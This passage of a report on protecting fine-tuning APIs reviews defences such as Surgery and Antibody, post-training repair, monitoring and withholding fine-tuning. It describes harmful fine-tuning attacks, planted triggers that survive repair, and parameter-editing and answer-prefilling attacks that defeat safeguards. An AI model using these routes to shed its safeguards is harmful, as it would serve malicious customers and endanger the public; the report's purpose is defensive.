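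The researchers tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, most of them mathematics problems. When the harmful share of the examples rose from 5% to 20%, the share of harmful answers rose from 21.0% to 28.0% without Surgery and from 8.8% to 9.3% with it. At a 10% harmful share, accuracy on the mathematics task was 68.5% with Surgery and 64.7% without it. Surgery added about three minutes to an 11-minute training run.

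When the learning rate was ten times higher, harmful answers rose to 23.3% even with Surgery. Accuracy on the task also collapsed, so a provider could disallow that setting without hurting legitimate customers. The explanation of why Surgery works is less certain than the results, because the paper contradicts itself on whether switching off the heads it associates with harm makes the model safer or more harmful.

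### Antibody

Nguyen and colleagues combine hardening with a constraint on training. Before release, Antibody tries to put the model where a small change in its parameters would teach it little harmful behaviour. The provider needs its own collection of harmful requests, paired with both refusals and compliant answers. Let L_harm be the loss on the compliant answers, which is high when the model is unlikely to produce them. The method measures

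$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

This is the most that a parameter change of size ρ or less could reduce the harmful loss. If it is small, the first harmful examples in a customer's file will produce only small gradients. The full objective before release is

$$L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_t L_{\text{sharp}} + \lambda_{\text{refusal}} L_{\text{refusal}}$$

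The first term trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and the third trains it to keep refusing after a simulated step of harmful training. The weight λ_t changes during training and falls to zero whenever ordinary safety training already reduces the sharpness enough.

During the customer's job, Antibody compares how likely the model is to give the customer's answer y with how likely it is to give a standard refusal y_r. It turns that score into a weight for each example in a batch of B:

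$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

Here τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose τ is 1 and a batch has two examples, a mathematics problem that scores 2 and a harmful request that scores −2. The mathematics problem gets 98% of the weight and the harmful request gets 2%.

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with 20 passes through 1,000 examples, a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful data. The undefended model had ordinary safety training and fine-tuning.

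| Harmful share of the data | Harmful answers, undefended | Harmful answers, Antibody | Task accuracy, undefended | Task accuracy, Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 12.2% | 15.8% |
| 5% | 10.7% | 1.1% | 11.8% | 14.6% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 1.0% | 11.4% | 15.4% |
| 15% | 19.1% | 1.1% | 10.9% | 15.4% |
| 20% | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| 25% | 27.9% | 1.3% | 10.5% | 14.4% |

The Antibody model's rate of harmful answers barely changes as the share of harmful data grows. If a provider tolerates harmful answers to at most 5% of test requests, linear interpolation between the first two rows puts the undefended model at that limit when about 1.7% of its fine-tuning data is harmful. For a customer's file that was 20% harmful, a filter would need to catch about 93% of the harmful examples to bring the share down to 1.7%. The Antibody model would stay within the 5% limit without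 a filter.

Both stages contributed. With 20% harmful data, reducing sharpness alone cut harmful answers from 23.9% to 13.0%. Weighting the examples lowered them to 4.4%, and the refusal term lowered them further to 1.2%. Results were similarly good for Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and for Llama-2-7B on film reviews and news articles.

Antibody did much worse on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Harmful answers fell only from 39.5% to 24.2%, and the task score dropped from 61.4% to 58.1%. This was a single run with 100 passes, but the length of training probably doesn't fully explain the result, because harmful answers stayed below 10% with 100 passes on mathematics. The result matters for providers whose customers are building general assistants.

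The weighting also gives no protection when every example in a batch is harmful and they all score about the same. The weights in each batch always add up to one, so each example gets its normal weight and training proceeds as usual. Only the hardening would help against a file like the ten harmful examples that corrupted GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nguyen and colleagues tested no data that was more than 25% harmful, so a provider would still need to reject mostly harmful files.

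The weighting also depends on the model recognising that it should refuse, so it would probably do little against slanted articles, insecure code or encoded content, which filters miss too. It could also give too little weight to legitimate examples used to train a violence classifier or a therapy tool, and the customer would get a worse model with no error message. The experiments don't rule out either problem, because the harmful data used for hardening, the harmful data in the customer's file and the test requests all came from the BeaverTails collection.

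### Repairing the tuned model

After training, the provider can try to restore the model's safety using one of several methods described by Nguyen and colleagues. Safe LoRA adjusts the adapter so that its changes stay within a set of directions considered safe. Antidote removes the parameters that appear to cause harmful behaviour. A third method merges the tuned model with the original to recover some of the original's safeguards.

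One advantage of repair is that it works on the finished model, whatever settings the customer chose. Souly and colleagues greatly weakened a planted trigger with only 100 corrective examples. However, Zhang and colleagues note that some repair methods are limited in what they can fix because they rely on a small set of test data to locate the damage. A hidden trigger that this data doesn't activate could easily survive.

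Repair could also spare some legitimate customers from rejection. If a tuned model failed its safety evaluation, the provider could repair it, test it again and release it if it passed. The provider would need to tell the customer about the repair, because it may also undo some of what the model learned about its task.

No defence is likely to work equally well on every model. Li and colleagues found that effectiveness depended on the model's architecture and its existing safety training, so a provider should measure the dose-response curve again after adding a defence.

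### Which failures carry over from open weights?

Some hardening methods fail badly when an attacker has the weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two of these methods, TAR and SEAM, against two attacks that involve no fine-tuning. One attack edits the model's parameters directly, and the other controls how the model's answer begins.

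When SEAM protected Llama 3.1 8B, direct editing raised the share of harmful answers on three benchmarks from at most 2% to between 73% and 96%. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 variations of the attack worked, so a single attempt would usually succeed less often. Controlling the opening raised the share only to between 6% and 10%.

The more damaging attack requires editing the model's parameters, which customers of a fine-tuning API cannot do. The other attack is possible if the API lets users write the start of the model's answer, but the provider can remove that feature. Providers can also make defences that operate during or after training part of every fine-tuning job, whereas an attacker with open weights can skip them.

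Other weaknesses carry over to closed models. If the provider trains all of a model's parameters, its defence may have the same problem as the hardening methods that PATCHER outperformed. If customers can raise the learning rate or the number of passes, they can move a job outside the range in which the defence works. Kuo and colleagues also found that these methods suppress harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them, so a customer who got around the defence in a closed model could still reach that knowledge.

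### Monitoring the model in use

Monitoring can catch harmful behaviour that appears only under conditions the provider did not test. Suppose a contaminated model misbehaves on one request in 10,000. A test of 1,000 requests like those customers send would have about a 10% chance of triggering the misbehaviour, while a million live requests would trigger it about 100 times.

Monitoring requests to a tuned model can also reveal the customer's intent, which is often unclear from the dataset. A single request about explosives may mean little, but hundreds sent to a newly tuned model suggest that the customer is malicious rather than careless. The provider can then review that customer's other fine-tuning jobs.

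Some systems prevent harm as well as detecting it. When OpenAI holds back an answer for further checks and it fails them, the user sees none of it. This may not apply to the older models that customers can fine-tune.

Blocking individual users is harder to get right. OpenAI's identifiers for end users are optional, and the company relies on customers to stop a blocked person from opening a new account. It currently cannot unblock an identifier, even one blocked by mistake. OpenAI also warns an organisation several days before cutting it off, which makes sense for a business with a few bad users. But a customer who corrupted a model on purpose could keep misusing it during those days, so disabling the tuned model at once would be safer.

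Monitoring works poorly when neither the request nor the answer looks harmful. For example, a developer who asks for a login page breaks no rule, and a general safety classifier may not flag the insecure code the model returns. The provider could also run a sample of live requests through the original model and look for systematic differences between the two models' answers, but this would require extra computing and more scrutiny of customers' data.

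### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

A provider can also follow Murphy and colleagues' advice to assess each tunable model as if its safeguards were gone, and offer fine-tuning only if the result is acceptable.

The best argument for this approach is that its conclusion doesn't depend on how good the provider's defences are. The earlier formula for expected damage was S × h(d). A worst-case assessment sets the harmfulness score h(d) to 1 for every dose, so the provider only has to estimate S, the damage a fully compliant model could do.

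The assessment should check whether fine-tuning can teach a model dangerous skills, as well as whether it stops the model from refusing harmful requests. A customer with thousands of specialised documents might make a model more capable than the version the provider tested. To check for this, the provider would have to fine-tune its own model for dangerous tasks, which is expensive and requires experts to judge the results.

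The approach also doesn't account for defences that work. Neither model in the earlier example would pass, because even the less capable one had an S of 1, above the provider's limit of 0.5. Good moderation and hardening might still make that model acceptable. A model that passes can produce harassment or bad medical advice after tuning, so the provider would still need moderation for those lesser harms.

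### Withholding fine-tuning from the most capable models

If a model fails a worst-case assessment, the provider can decline to offer it for fine-tuning. Only this option guarantees that no customer will corrupt the model through the fine-tuning API, which matters most when even one corrupted copy would be intolerable. People can still misuse the original model through clever prompts.

Customers whose tasks need both a strong model and specialised training would be worse off. Some would move to a weaker closed model, and others to an open-weight model, where nobody checks the fine-tuning data.

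This drawback may be shrinking as models get better at following written instructions. OpenAI appears to have given the same reason for closing its fine-tuning service. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells tools for working with models in other ways and so has a commercial interest in that explanation. The article also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, another AI tools company, who argues that a small group of firms with their own machine-learning teams is training models more than ever. Prompting is evidently not a full substitute for those firms.

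Neither the quoted passages nor the fine-tuning entry in OpenAI's deprecation schedule mentions safety. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, one participant guessed, without offering evidence, that OpenAI was short of computing power. The wind-down therefore shouldn't count as a provider withholding fine-tuning for safety reasons.

A provider could instead let only vetted customers fine-tune its strongest models. OpenAI already runs a special access programme for life-science researchers who need a less restricted version of its services. A similar programme for fine-tuning would leave far fewer jobs to check, so the provider could audit each one closely.
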